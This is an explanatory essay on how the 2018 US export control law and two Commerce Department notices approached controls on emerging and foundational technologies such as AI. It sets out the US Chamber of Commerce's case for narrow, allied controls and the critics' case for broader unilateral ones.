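# The US Chamber of Commerce on export controls for emerging and foundational technologies

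## The 2018 law and the two Commerce Department notices

Export controls are rules about which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country, where they may go and who may have them. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, runs the controls on "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. In August 2018, the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) gave BIS a permanent legal basis for this work and the new task of helping to find and control "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. Congress did not define either term. BIS published two notices asking the public how to define them, one in November 2018 for emerging technologies, including artificial intelligence, and one in August 2020 for foundational technologies.

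The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, argued for narrow controls that allies would also adopt. Its members range from small businesses and local chambers to industry associations and global corporations, according to its *About Us* page.

### How a US export control works

BIS keeps a Commerce Control List of items that need a licence for at least some destinations. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021), a guide for Congress, explains how the list works. Each entry has a classification number, a technical description and a reason for control, such as national security or anti-terrorism. An exporter finds the entry that fits the product, then checks whether that reason calls for a licence in the buyer's country. Anti-terrorism controls, for instance, apply to North Korea, Cuba, Iran and Syria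 and do not affect most other trade.

Most products are not on the list. Unlisted products that still fall under the Export Administration Regulations, the BIS rulebook, belong to a residual class called EAR99, and a company can usually ship them without a licence. The exceptions depend on the destination, the buyer and the use. For example, BIS can block the export of even an unlisted item to a weapons programme. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, EAR99 also includes technologies that may be sensitive in light of China's dual-use programmes.

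In practice, few exports need a licence. Nearly 97 per cent of US trade by value fell under the regulations in 2019, but only 13.7 per cent of exports were on the list, and only 0.4 per cent, worth $6.3 billion, required a licence. BIS approved about 85 per cent of the applications for tangible items, returned 13 per cent without action and denied just over 1 per cent. Fergusson and colleagues point out that the refusal rate is low partly because exporters who expect a refusal may never apply.

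A company may need an export licence to share technology inside the United States, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats the release of controlled know-how or source code to a foreign national there as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. If BIS listed a machine-learning technique and required a licence for China, a California firm would need a licence before teaching the technique to its own Chinese engineer on a work visa. According to BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs*, the rule does not apply to permanent residents, people with refugee protection, or "fundamental research", whose results scientists ordinarily publish. Chinese nationals accounted for about 44 per cent of the deemed export licences that BIS reviewed in 2019.

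Most entries on the list follow commitments that the United States has made in four international groups. One of these, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has 42 member countries, which agree on common lists of arms and dual-use goods but cannot block one another's sales. Controls adopted by such a group are called multilateral, while those the United States applies alone are unilateral. If a buyer can get a comparable product from another country, which trade lawyers call foreign availability, a unilateral control means that the American seller loses the order and the buyer is no worse off. Congress has told the government to consider foreign availability since 1969.

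### Why Congress wrote section 1758

Section 1758, the part of ECRA that deals with emerging and foundational technologies, originated in a bill about investment. In November 2017 Senator John Cornyn introduced the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA) to widen the powers of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), the interagency body that reviews foreign takeovers of US businesses for national security risks. Cornyn was concerned about China, particularly joint ventures there. CFIUS could intervene if a US company sold its chip business to a Chinese buyer, but not if the company taught a Chinese partner to run the same production line. BIS might also have already lifted its controls on that generation of chip.

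The original bill would have let CFIUS review any type of arrangement in which a US company with critical technology gave a foreign partner intellectual property together with related support. The clause, which the law firm Cleary Gottlieb quotes, exempted ordinary dealings with customers. Industry groups objected. According to Covington's *CFIUS Developments Senate Banking Committee Releases Draft Managers Amendment to FIRRMA* (2018), a Senate committee draft of May 2018 replaced the review of outbound transfers with a new export control process. Another law firm, Gibson Dunn (2018), wrote that the change came after "months of intense lobbying".

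Hanke (2021), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, gives the fullest account of that fight, but it is partisan because David Hanke had drafted the bill as Cornyn's aide. Hanke blames technology and manufacturing companies with large operations in China. They preferred to leave decisions about outbound technology with the Commerce Department, which in Hanke's view worried far less about know-how reaching China. According to Hanke, the Chamber was later one of three associations that led business support for the final law, in part because ECRA came with it. The Chamber therefore accepted section 1758 as part of a package. It is unclear from Hanke's testimony whether the Chamber had also lobbied against the joint venture clause.

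The version of the bill that the Senate passed on 18 June 2018 would have let CFIUS decide which further technologies were essential to national security. House negotiators, under what Hanke calls "a burst of last-minute lobbying", gave that power to Commerce instead.

This background helps explain the two undefined adjectives. "Foundational" referred to mature technologies, such as older semiconductors, that BIS had released from strict control although US firms still held valuable know-how about them. "Emerging" referred to technologies that no control list yet covered, developed by start-ups in which Chinese investors were buying minority stakes. A Pentagon study that Hanke cites found that Chinese investors took part in 10 to 16 per cent of all venture deals from 2015 to 2017.

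### What section 1758 requires

The text now stands in title 50 of the U.S. Code, as section 4817. It starts with a search. The President must set up a "regular, ongoing interagency process" in which Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies identify technologies that are essential to national security and that do not already count as critical technologies under the investment law. The agencies draw on public and classified information, on what CFIUS has learned from its reviews, and on the advice of outside committees. They must take three things into account:

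1. how the technologies are developing in foreign countries;
2. what a control might do to their development in the United States;
3. how effective a control would be in limiting their spread abroad.

These factors gave business its best legal basis for opposing broad controls. In the law review note *AI Export Controls*, Cremean (2025) treats them as a balancing test and concludes that any controls on AI should be narrow. But the law only requires agencies to take the factors into account. Congress did not say how much weight each should get, or that an unfavorable finding on one rules out a control.

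The process must also include a period for public comment. Once the agencies have identified a technology, Commerce must control it but has wide discretion over how strictly. It can act quickly through interim measures, such as telling a single company that it needs a licence. At a minimum, Commerce must require a licence for exports to any country under a US embargo, including an arms embargo. China is under a US arms embargo, so exporting any technology identified through the process to China would require a licence.

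Congress then relaxed the minimum licensing requirement for ordinary business. Commerce need not require a licence when a company sells a finished product along with the technology that it generally supplies to customers, when it buys from a foreign supplier that gains no wider rights in its technology, or when it contributes to an industry standards body. Commerce also need not require one for integration services that a company generally offers, or for equipment that comes with operating instructions if the buyer could not use the equipment to produce critical technologies.

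In the last step, the State Department must propose each identified technology to the relevant multilateral group. If the group has not adopted it within three years of the proposal, the responsible agency may decide whether national security warrants keeping the unilateral control. Hanke described the unilateral phase as "limited to a three-year period", but the statute sets no expiry date for the control. BIS also does not have to wait for allies before it acts. In ECRA's statement of policy, Congress called for this work in addition to the traditional updating of the multilateral lists.

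Under FIRRMA, a technology that BIS controls under section 1758 also becomes a "critical technology". CFIUS can then review even a small foreign stake in a US company that makes or develops it, if the investor gets a board or observer seat, access to non-public technical information, or a say in decisions about the technology. This could matter more than the licence requirement to a start-up that exports nothing but needs foreign capital. In September 2020 the government made some CFIUS filings compulsory where the company would need an export licence to send its technology to the investor.

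CFIUS in turn depended on BIS, because it had no power over minority investments in technologies that BIS had not controlled. In 2021, Hanke gave the example of a Chinese or Russian state-owned enterprise that takes 10 per cent of a leading US machine-learning company and a seat on its board. CFIUS could not review the deal unless the government had already put export controls on that specific technology. A narrow BIS list therefore limited which investments CFIUS could review, whatever the list's merits as export policy.

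### The notice of 19 November 2018

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began its public search for emerging technologies to control with its *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018). This advance notice of proposed rulemaking requested comment before BIS had drafted any rule, and it imposed no control. BIS wanted criteria for identifying technologies that are essential to national security, for example because they have uses in weapons, intelligence collection or terrorism, or could give the United States "a qualitative military or intelligence advantage".

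It named 14 "representative" categories in which it meant to look: biotechnology; AI and machine learning; positioning, navigation and timing; microprocessors; advanced computing; data analytics; quantum information and sensing; logistics; additive manufacturing, or 3D printing; robotics; brain-computer interfaces; hypersonics; advanced materials; and advanced surveillance. Under the AI heading stood eleven items:

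- neural networks and deep learning, with classification, the prediction of time series and the modelling of brains as examples;
- evolutionary and genetic computation, which breeds solutions by variation and selection;
- reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards;
- computer vision, such as the recognition of objects;
- expert systems, including those that support decisions or teach;
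- speech and audio processing;
- natural language processing, with machine translation as the example;
- planning, which took in both scheduling and game playing;
- the manipulation of audio and video, as in cloned voices and deepfakes;
- AI cloud technologies;
- AI chipsets.

The eleven items cover most of AI as it stood in 2018. Expert systems were already decades old, and translation and scheduling programs were everyday products. Nine of the items are methods or applications, and only the last two concern the computing power AI runs on.

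BIS said that it was looking within the categories for specific technologies on which it could impose effective controls that would "avoid negatively impacting U.S. leadership" in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing. It did not propose to control everything on the list, which would have been drastic. It also said that it did not want to control fundamental research or change the controls on technology already described in the Commerce Control List. Still, a company that found "natural language processing" in the Federal Register notice could not tell which of its products, if any, would end up needing a licence.

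BIS asked seven questions. The first four were how to define emerging technology, what criteria would identify the important technologies within each category, what sources could help identify them, and which other categories to consider. BIS then asked how far the technologies had developed in the United States and elsewhere, and how controls would affect US technological leadership. The last question invited any other approach, including a test based on a technology's stage of development. Two of the three statutory factors appear in these questions almost unchanged, but BIS asked no separate question about the third, whether a control would stop a technology from spreading. Separately, BIS asked for views on treating emerging and foundational technologies as different types.

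The notice's public docket was BIS-2018-0024, its agency docket number was 180712626-8840-01, and its regulatory identifier was RIN 0694-AH61. Comments were due by 19 December 2018, but the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the deadline to 10 January 2019 after members of the public asked for more time.

### The notice of 27 August 2020

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published *Identification and Review of Controls for Certain Foundational Technologies* in 2020, twenty-one months after the first notice. Unlike the first notice, it gave no list of categories. It focused on items already on sale under light controls, because Section 1758 excludes anything that is already a critical technology, including the more strictly controlled part of the Commerce Control List. That leaves EAR99 items and the entries that BIS controls only for reasons such as anti-terrorism, crime control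 or short supply. BIS proposed to ask which of these deserved stricter controls because a present or potential use posed a threat. It also interpreted "technologies" broadly, to cover physical goods and software as well as know-how.

BIS named, as a possible starting point, items that already needed a licence for military users or uses. They included semiconductor manufacturing equipment and its software tools, lasers, sensors and underwater systems, and BIS linked many of them to domestic military innovation in China, Russia or Venezuela. Controlling them as foundational technologies would have been a large step. A military end-use control depends on who the buyer is and how they intend to use the item, whereas under section 1758 the same machine would in principle need a licence for every customer in China, including civilian chip factories.

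BIS suggested that illegal attempts by foreign buyers to obtain an item could be one kind of evidence that their militaries or intelligence services might depend on US technology. Most of its eight questions resembled those of 2018, covering definition, sources, criteria, the state of development at home and abroad, the effect on US development, and other approaches. One new question asked about enabling equipment, such as tools for testing and certification. Another asked for examples of controls based on the end use or end user, either instead of or in addition to controls on the technology, so companies could propose restrictions on particular buyers.

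Comments on docket BIS-2020-0029 (agency docket number 200824-0224, RIN 0694-AH80) were first due on 26 October 2020. On 9 October, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Identification and Review of Controls for Certain Foundational Technologies; Correction* (2020) extended the deadline to 9 November and clarified that companies could submit confidential business information if they also filed a public version. BIS received several dozen comments, by Hanke's count, compared with more than 200 on the first notice.

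## What the Chamber asked for and why

The Chamber's first documented response to the 2018 notice was a request for more time. On 28 November, nine days after BIS published the notice, the Chamber and 13 other associations asked the Commerce Department to extend the comment period from 30 days to 90. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2018) published their letter, whose signatories included Business Roundtable, which represents the chief executives of large companies, and trade groups for manufacturing, software and biotechnology. The associations recognised "legitimate national security concerns" behind the new law, but wrote that companies could not properly study so wide a range of technologies in a month. BIS extended the period to 52 days. The associations took no position in the letter on AI or on how strict any control should be.

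No text of the Chamber's own comments on either notice has been found, if it filed any, so the best guide to its position is what it wrote later. The fullest statement is the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council* (2022), a set of recommendations to the Commerce Department and the European Commission. It was written three years after the first notice, for a forum on transatlantic cooperation, which may account for some of its emphasis on allies. But the Chamber also wrote there that it had "long supported" coordination with allies, and its China Center had recommended the same in February 2021. Other business groups made similar arguments in their comments on the two notices, often in more detail. Those comments show how businesses argued the case at the time, though not in the Chamber's own words.

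### A specific risk behind each control

The Chamber wanted governments to identify a threat first and then decide which technologies to control. In 2022 it asked them to prioritize technologies that confer a "significant, quantifiable" military, intelligence or strategic advantage, and to publicly explain the reason for each set of controls.

The chip industry's trade body had already turned a similar idea into a draft legal definition. In its comments of 10 January 2019, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2019) proposed that BIS call a technology "emerging" only if it was still in development, if BIS had shown that it was essential to national security, and if it met four further conditions:

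1. someone would need it to develop specific and identifiable weapons, intelligence or terrorist applications;
2. it would give the United States a specific and identifiable military or intelligence advantage;
3. it was neither available nor under development in foreign countries;
4. no existing multilateral control covered it.

Even then, BIS could not have listed the technology if a unilateral control would harm American research into it. Very little AI technology could have met all these conditions. The third alone would have excluded any technique that a foreign laboratory was also developing. The Chamber called its standards "no more than a distillation" of ECRA, but this overstates the case. Congress told the agencies to consider foreign development and domestic research, while under the Chamber's wording either foreign development or harm to domestic research would have been enough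 to block a control.

Its argument about the burden of proof is better. A chip company has no access to intelligence about foreign weapons programmes, so it cannot say which threat a control should address, while government officials know less than the company's engineers about what a given design can do. The association wrote that if BIS first named the threat, the two sides could "work backwards together" to the technology that mattered. BIS had listed general security concerns and 14 categories of technology in its 2018 notice without connecting them. The association added that existing rules already covered technology required to develop military items, including at the prototype stage, so little could be left to be controlled under section 1758.

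Identifying a specific risk is harder for AI, and also more important. In its comments on the first notice, Business Roundtable called AI a "general purpose" technology that could be used in nearly every part of the economy. The same kind of neural network can sort fruit, read X-rays or pick out targets, so a control on the method would affect farms and hospitals as well as arms makers. Business Roundtable concluded that BIS should choose its criteria narrowly and consult industry at each step. The Center for Data Innovation (2018), a think tank, went further and urged BIS to leave AI and machine learning out of export controls.

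The Chamber's 2022 submission did not mention AI by name, but it argued that governments should control "chokepoints" rather than "more diffuse technology or goods such as software and algorithms", where enforcement is more difficult. Anyone who has a program can copy it and send it abroad in seconds, whereas an advanced chip has to be made in a factory. Most of the AI items in the 2018 notice were methods or applications and would not have qualified as chokepoints. AI chips could qualify if few companies were able to make them. The Chamber's case for narrow controls therefore left room for strict controls on hardware.

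When the risk lay more with the buyer than with the product, the Chamber preferred restrictions on particular uses and users. It wanted governments to identify those uses and users because companies do not have access to the same intelligence. Microsoft had proposed much the same in its comments on the 2018 notice.

### Technology that buyers can get elsewhere

Many companies complained that BIS's categories of emerging technologies included technologies that had been around for a long time. *Defining "Emerging Technologies"* (Lichtenbaum, Ban and Johnson) surveys the more than 230 public comments on the first notice. Amazon told BIS that five of the 14 categories, including AI and machine learning, were "ubiquitous" products of decades of development. IBM called for new controls on a "narrow list" of technologies, but *Research Stakeholders Urge Caution in Creating Export Controls for 'Emerging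 Technologies'* (Schwarber, 2019) reports that it also objected that many of the categories included "longstanding and widely used technologies with global availability".

This is a good reason not to control a whole category, but it isn't enough to decide whether to control the newest work within one. Although machine learning is decades old, a particular technique may be only a few months old and known to a single laboratory. To decide whether to control such techniques, BIS would have to check foreign availability technology by technology.

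The Semiconductor Industry Association suggested that BIS do so by asking each company which foreign competitors could readily step in if it could not ship. Companies rarely know the technical details of a rival's product, but they usually know who would take the order. Chip buyers commonly keep at least two suppliers in different countries in case one cannot ship. If a company could name a competitor and reasonably support its answer, the association said, BIS should generally not impose a new unilateral control. For microprocessors, it pointed to Fujitsu in Japan and Huawei's chip subsidiary, HiSilicon, in China.

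The test is practical, but much of the evidence would come from the companies with the most to lose from a control. The test also leaves open how good a substitute has to be. A foreign processor that runs at half the speed may be good enough for office work but useless for designing weapons. The Chamber also wrote in 2022 that industry was likely to know more than governments about foreign availability. It proposed trade impact assessments, in which officials would weigh what a control could restrict against the worldwide supply of similar technology.

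### Controls that allies share

A government that wants to control a technology that foreign suppliers also sell needs those suppliers' governments to cooperate. The Chamber said a unilateral control can fail because other countries lack the legal power to impose a similar one, choose not to, or grant licences more freely. To close these gaps, it wanted the United States and the European Union to bring in Japan, Canada, the United Kingdom and South Korea. It also asked them to keep working through the Wassenaar Arrangement and other standing groups, but thought a smaller "plurilateral" set of countries could act faster and on narrower targets.

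One of Business Roundtable's two historical cases concerned chipmaking machines. In 2002 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found US policy on exporting chip technology to China "unclear and inconsistent". According to Business Roundtable, American rules did not specify what level of technology a company could export, so other Wassenaar members did not enforce similar controls. China kept obtaining the equipment, and American manufacturers lost market share to Japanese ones. The case links the Chamber's two main requests, since allies would struggle to copy a rule whose limits are unclear.

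The other case was commercial satellites, which the United States placed under strict unilateral controls in the late 1990s, regardless of how sensitive each item was. In April 2012, the State and Defense Departments reported to Congress that the controls were harming the US space industry and that easing them would serve national security. This is stronger evidence than a trade association's forecast because it came from the departments responsible for security and described harm that was already occurring.

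Evidence about China is more ambiguous. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Understanding U.S.-China Decoupling* (2021), a study with the research firm Rhodium Group, reported that the Chinese camera maker Hikvision was switching to non-American suppliers. Huawei had already replaced American chips in its smartphones and advanced 5G base stations. The study's contributors expected substitution across the market to take years, but warned that unrestricted customers might also come to see American suppliers as unreliable. Yet Hikvision and Huawei were both on the Entity List, BIS's list of particular buyers subject to a licence requirement. The Chamber preferred such restrictions on specific users to broad rules on technology, but the two companies' reactions show that narrow controls can also drive buyers away.

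The chip association had written in 2019 that some multinational customers were already starting to "design out" American components. It did not name them, and it acknowledged that some had reasons unrelated to export controls.

### A worked example

Suppose a California company sells image-recognition software that finds faults in photographs of circuit boards. It earns $100 million a year, $30 million of it from factories in China, and spends 18 per cent of its revenue on research. A South Korean company sells an equally good program. The Chinese army would like to adapt either product to find vehicles in drone footage.

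Under a broad unilateral control, BIS lists image-recognition software, makes no exception for ordinary sales and refuses licences for China. The factories and the army both buy from the Korean company instead, so the United States gains no security from the control. The California company loses $30 million in sales and, if it keeps the same ratio of research to sales, cuts research by $5.4 million a year.

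Under a narrow shared control, the United States and South Korea both require a licence for software designed to identify military vehicles, and for any sale of image-recognition software to the Chinese armed forces. Neither company can openly supply the army, but both keep their factory customers, and the California company's research budget stays the same.

The second arrangement looks much better, but only if South Korea agrees to the rule and enforces it, and the army cannot obtain the factory version through a civilian company and retrain it. There must also be no third supplier, which is doubtful in this field because the Chamber's own study mentions SenseTime and Megvii, two Chinese companies that specialise in AI and visual recognition. If their software were as good, a shared control on software would achieve little more than a unilateral one, though it would cost the California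 company less. The two governments would do better to control something the Chinese companies could not get at home, such as the chips on which the software runs, as the Chamber's chokepoint argument also implies.

### Sales, research and staff

The chip industry had a particular reason to fear losing foreign customers. In its comments on the first notice, the Semiconductor Industry Association said that American chip companies spent an average of 18 per cent of their revenue on research and development. In its comments on the second notice, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2020) added that more than 80 per cent of the industry's sales were overseas. Those sales pay for research, the research produces better chips, and better chips win more sales. The association called this a "virtuous cycle", a phrase it borrowed from the Boston Consulting Group. A control that cut foreign sales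 could slow the cycle and so weaken the technological lead that the control was supposed to protect.

In its 2021 study, the Chamber estimated that American chip companies would lose between $54 billion and $124 billion in output if they lost access to their Chinese customers, with $12 billion of research spending and more than 100,000 jobs at risk. These figures assume near-complete separation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2021) explained in its announcement of the study that it generally assumed flows between the two countries would fall to zero, because this gave the most complete picture of where relations were heading. BIS was considering controls on selected technologies, which would have cost far less. The Chamber also acknowledged in the study that it had left out any benefit to security, so the study cannot show whether a given control's benefits would outweigh its economic cost.

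In 2022 the Chamber added a strategic argument to the commercial one. It saw "national security benefits" in having adversaries rely on certain American and European technologies, and feared that they would build their own if the supply stopped.

Companies also worried about losing staff, because the deemed export rule covers foreign engineers working in the United States. The chip association predicted that these engineers would usually leave for foreign competitors if significant controls applied to their work. It asked BIS to exempt regular full-time employees, while Google sought an exemption from the deemed export rule itself. Facebook told BIS that AI research in particular was "inherently international". Schwarber reported that the National Venture Capital Association thought the licences would be a "tremendous burden" for small, fast-growing start-ups, which often recruit abroad.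 In 2022 the Chamber said that people trained by American and European institutions might go to work for rivals.

### What changed in the second round

The second notice dealt with products already on the market, which strengthened the argument from foreign availability. In its 2020 comments, the chip association called foundational technologies "mature and likely to be ubiquitous" and said emerging ones were less well defined and less likely to be widely available. Business Roundtable's *Comment on Advanced Notice of Proposed Rulemaking Regarding the Identification and Review* asked BIS to explain how a control could stop the spread of something that was by definition common.

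However, that definition was their own, because Congress had not supplied one. A mature technology can also come from very few companies, as the chip association conceded when it wrote that foundational technologies were widely available "even if there are a small number of suppliers". In that case, a few governments can control the whole supply. In 2019 the association had asked BIS to delay new controls until a technology could come under multilateral ones. By 2020 it was also willing to accept a plurilateral arrangement among the countries that produce semiconductors, and it allowed for unilateral action in an emergency.

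Nineteen associations, not including the Chamber, sent BIS a joint letter on 9 November 2020 (Semiconductor Industry Association, 2020). They asked for a definition "narrowly tailored to discrete security risks" and warned that unilateral controls could leave the United States "designed out" of a technology as other markets moved ahead. BIS had proposed to look for technologies to control among items that already needed a licence for military users in certain countries, under a rule it had recently widened. The associations' most specific objection was that this rule probably dealt with the security concern already, so a further control would mainly burden civilian trade.

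Business Roundtable and the chip association also made a legal objection, that section 1758 covers only "technology", which ECRA defines as information needed to develop, produce or use an item. BIS had announced that it would read the word to include goods and software. Under the groups' narrower reading, BIS could have used section 1758 to control the know-how for building a chipmaking machine, but not the machine itself or the program that ran it. Much of what BIS had suggested in the second notice would have fallen outside the section. Business would have gained less in practice than this suggests, because both groups accepted that BIS could still control goods and software under its other powers in ECRA.

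## The case for broader and unilateral controls

Although business groups feared that BIS would control too much, their critics complained that it had controlled almost nothing. The most detailed complaint came from the majority staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, who reviewed BIS for the committee's Republican chairman, Michael McCaul, in January 2024. They argued that, because of China's subsidies and its methods of acquiring foreign technology, the United States could not stay ahead just by innovating faster and also had to deny or delay China's access to critical technologies.

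### Slow work and missing controls

The staff wrote that BIS had not identified any foundational technologies more than five years after Congress passed section 1758. It had controlled some emerging technologies, but nearly all of those controls came through the Wassenaar Arrangement. The staff said that Wassenaar usually takes several years to adopt a control, and that the technology has already "emerged" by then.

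Stephen Coonen had made much the same complaint to the House select committee on China the previous July, in *Emerging Technology and the Failure of US Export Control Policies* (2023). He had worked on export controls at the Defense Department for nearly 14 years before resigning in protest at the policy on China. The White House had listed 19 critical and emerging technologies with more than 100 subfields. Coonen said that, apart from narrow controls on semiconductors and some biological technologies, almost none of them needed a licence.

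Coonen blamed this partly on the precision that BIS demanded. Technical parameters are hard to write for a technology that is still changing, so Pentagon engineers could not get controls on some technologies they considered dangerous. Business groups had asked for narrow definitions so that companies would know what was covered, but Coonen thought such definitions made controls easy to evade. Nvidia, for example, had redesigned its AI chips to fall outside the limits that BIS set in October 2022.

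Before that date, Nvidia could sell its most powerful graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, to ordinary Chinese customers without a licence. BIS had named AI chipsets in its notice almost four years earlier. This is the critics' best example because the delay involved a product that BIS had already identified and could describe precisely.

### Commercial interests inside the licensing system

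The House staff thought BIS was slow because it belonged to the Commerce Department, which promotes exports. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former acting head of BIS, told Congress that it saw itself more as an export promoter than as a security regulator. The staff also pointed out that in 2015, a year after China set up a $150 billion fund for chip factories, BIS lifted controls on the sale to China of certain chipmaking tools, including some for lithography, which prints circuits onto silicon.

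They found a similar bias in licensing. When departments disagree about an application, it goes to an Operating Committee, whose chair, a BIS official, can usually overrule the others. In fiscal year 2019 the committee decided 179 cases without consensus, and in 23 of them the chair went against the majority. The staff wanted the committee to decide by majority vote.

Wolf (2024), in *Testimony before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, defended the process. Kevin Wolf oversaw export licensing at Commerce under President Obama and later advised companies as a lawyer. Of the 41,446 applications that BIS processed in fiscal 2021, only 568 reached the Operating Committee and 80 went on to a higher panel, where each department has one vote. Wolf argued that because the other departments can appeal, they had either agreed to each licence that BIS issued or chosen not to contest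 it further.

Wolf's figures suggest that open disputes over licences are rare, but they don't address the complaint about section 1758, because other departments never review exports that need no licence. According to the House staff and Coonen, BIS made the final decision on which items were controlled, and the other departments could not appeal.

### Restrictions on particular buyers

The Chamber preferred to restrict particular users when the risk came from the buyer. The House staff and Coonen doubted that this could work in China, where the government's policy of "military-civil fusion" is meant to give the armed forces access to any useful technology in private hands. Between 2016 and 2021, American officials made an average of 55 inspections a year in China, while roughly 4,000 licences were active. They had to request a visit within 180 days of shipment, whereas in other countries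 they had up to five years.

Companies could also change their names or structure. After BIS put Huawei on the Entity List, Huawei sold its Honor business, which was still unlisted when the staff wrote. SenseTime told investors that being on the Entity List had done it no material harm, and its lawyer concluded that the restriction covered only its Beijing unit. The staff proposed listing whole corporate groups, which would fit the Chamber's preference for controls on users. But they also wanted BIS to refuse all exports to China of items controlled for national security reasons, whoever the buyer was.

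### The objection to waiting for allies

The Wassenaar Arrangement decides by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block any new control. At their December 2022 meeting, the members agreed on little beyond grammatical changes. Wolf guessed at the time that Russia had vetoed everything of substance. The House staff also contrasted Wassenaar with CoCom, the Cold War group of American allies. Any CoCom member could stop another from selling a controlled technology to the Soviet Union, whereas Wassenaar members cannot block one another's sales.

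Companies can keep selling while multilateral talks go on. Coonen said Wassenaar controls arrived years late and only in a form the least willing member would accept. Coonen believed officials who did not want to restrict trade found it convenient to keep repeating that multilateral controls were best.

Coonen also told the committee that a unilateral control under section 1758 expires if no multilateral control replaces it within three years. The statute sets no such time limit, so BIS has more freedom to act alone than Coonen thought.

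*Mandate for Leadership*, the 2023 programme for the next conservative president from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, urged BIS to use that freedom. Thomas Gilman wrote in its chapter *Department of Commerce* that BIS should "move unilaterally while it works with allies" on matching rules. He counted just over 40 emerging and foundational technologies under control and thought this far short of what Congress intended. The chapter proposed letting any company, private body or part of the government nominate a technology for control at any time. BIS would publish the nominations every quarter but keep the nominators' names confidential, so a company could anonymously nominate a rival's product. According to the National Law Review, two people credited on the chapter, James Rockas and Robert Burkett, later became deputy under secretary and chief of staff at BIS.

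Like the Chamber, the House staff wanted allied controls. They recommended agreements with smaller groups of countries on AI, quantum technology and biotechnology, which is close to the plurilateral approach the Chamber had proposed in 2022. The staff and the Chamber disagreed mainly over what the United States should do until its allies agreed to controls.

### Which parts of AI a government can control

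Some specialists thought the case for controls depended on the technology. Jason Matheny, who directed Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), responded to the first BIS notice on the center's behalf in *ANPRM on Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2019). He considered AI software, AI chips and the machines that make the chips, and recommended controls mainly on the machines.

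Matheny considered software a poor target for controls because it is easy to copy or steal and hard to define legally. An effective rule would have to list algorithms, model designs, datasets and the numerical weights produced by training. Careful researchers would then share less than the law allowed, and reckless ones would exploit its ambiguities. He also expected controls to drive away foreign researchers and damage the government's fragile relations with AI companies. He made exceptions for products with an obvious potential for abuse, such as biometric tools for mass surveillance and components of automated censorship systems.

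Matheny called AI chips "not currently desirable" as a point of control because most exported chips would do no harm and selling them kept foreign buyers dependent on American suppliers. US controls had already stopped Intel from supplying processors for a Chinese supercomputer, the Sunway TaihuLight. China used its own processors instead, and within 18 months the machine was the fastest in the world. Intel lost hundreds of millions of dollars in sales, and the money and experience went to Chinese chip designers.

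Chipmaking equipment was different because very few companies could build it. One lithography system cost $120 million, and the machines were too large and fragile to smuggle easily. Existing controls on the equipment had not led buyers to develop their own. American companies held 47 per cent of the world market, Japanese companies 30 per cent and Dutch companies more than 17 per cent. The United States could therefore control less than half of the supply alone, but about 94 per cent if it acted with Japan and the Netherlands.

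Matheny's advice on software and equipment fits the Chamber's later argument for controlling chokepoints. It also shows that in 2019 a security research group with no products to sell shared much of the industry's fear of broad AI controls.

Eric Hirschhorn, who led BIS until 2017, was also cautious at a July 2019 hearing, recorded in the Senate Banking Committee's *Export Control Reform Implementation* (2020). He said officials cannot write a precise rule for a new technology until people start applying it in specific ways. He advised waiting until military applications "begin to jell" and then controlling those, with allies if possible. He said it might already be too late to control foundational technologies, since most were available abroad. The House staff instead read section 1758 to mean that BIS should control a technology before the government understands it, and release it once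 officials have dealt with the risks.

### When acting alone works

Wolf took a middle position. Wolf said that where American companies dominate a market, a unilateral control almost always works in the short term. It can apply to foreign companies too, because BIS claims jurisdiction over some goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. According to Wolf, every semiconductor in the world is made partly with American equipment. But the rule gives foreign manufacturers a reason to replace their American tools, and once they do, it no longer applies to them.

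Wolf would therefore act alone in a few cases:

- where the item could help a government abuse human rights, since the United States should not wait for others before refusing to supply instruments of torture;
- where the United States has a unique advantage in a technology and national security requires a control;
- where a control would prevent harm to soldiers or others;
- where an emerging or foundational technology needs urgent control under section 1758 and allies are likely to follow soon.

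Otherwise Wolf wanted the countries that produce a technology to control it together. This had begun in 2023, when Japan and the Netherlands restricted some chipmaking equipment. In 2024 several Wassenaar members, including Britain, France and Spain, separately adopted controls that Russia and others had blocked in the group. Officials nicknamed this approach "Wassenaar Minus One". Wolf proposed a new standing regime and a special envoy to negotiate with allies full time. The United States could also offer allies rewards, such as lower tariffs or easier access to government contracts.

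### Where the two sides part

One dispute is over how long an American lead lasts. Coonen thought that several, if not all, emerging technologies had few foreign suppliers, so a control could take effect before China found a substitute. Business groups replied that customers start looking for substitutes as soon as they expect a control. The TaihuLight supercomputer is evidence for the business groups' view and chipmaking equipment is evidence for Coonen's, so the answer depends on the technology. A delay may also be worthwhile if it keeps a better weapon out of use for several years. The chip association's 2019 definition, which excluded anything under development abroad, did not account for this benefit.

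Coonen also believed that allies follow when the United States goes first, as they did with controls over abuses in Xinjiang and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Business groups replied that foreign governments may lack the legal power or the will to follow. The response to Ukraine is weak evidence that allies would follow on China, since many already saw Russia as a threat. Wolf found that most people at export control conferences abroad did not accept the security case against China, and summed up a common view as "North Korea is a threat. China is a market." Japan and the Netherlands restricted equipment, but by May 2024 no other country had copied the American controls on Entity List companies or on citizens who help China make advanced chips. Some foreigners quietly welcomed the American rules because they helped their own companies.

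The sides also disagree about how much new controls would harm American research. Coonen put licensed exports of militarily useful technology to China at $1.1 billion in 2022, or 0.7 per cent of all US exports there. This figure is too narrow for judging new controls because it excludes the technologies that Coonen complained were being sold without a licence. The House staff themselves reported that BIS had approved licences worth $100 billion for two Chinese companies, Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, in six months. Companies may not have shipped all the goods, but the trade at stake was clearly much larger than $1.1 billion.

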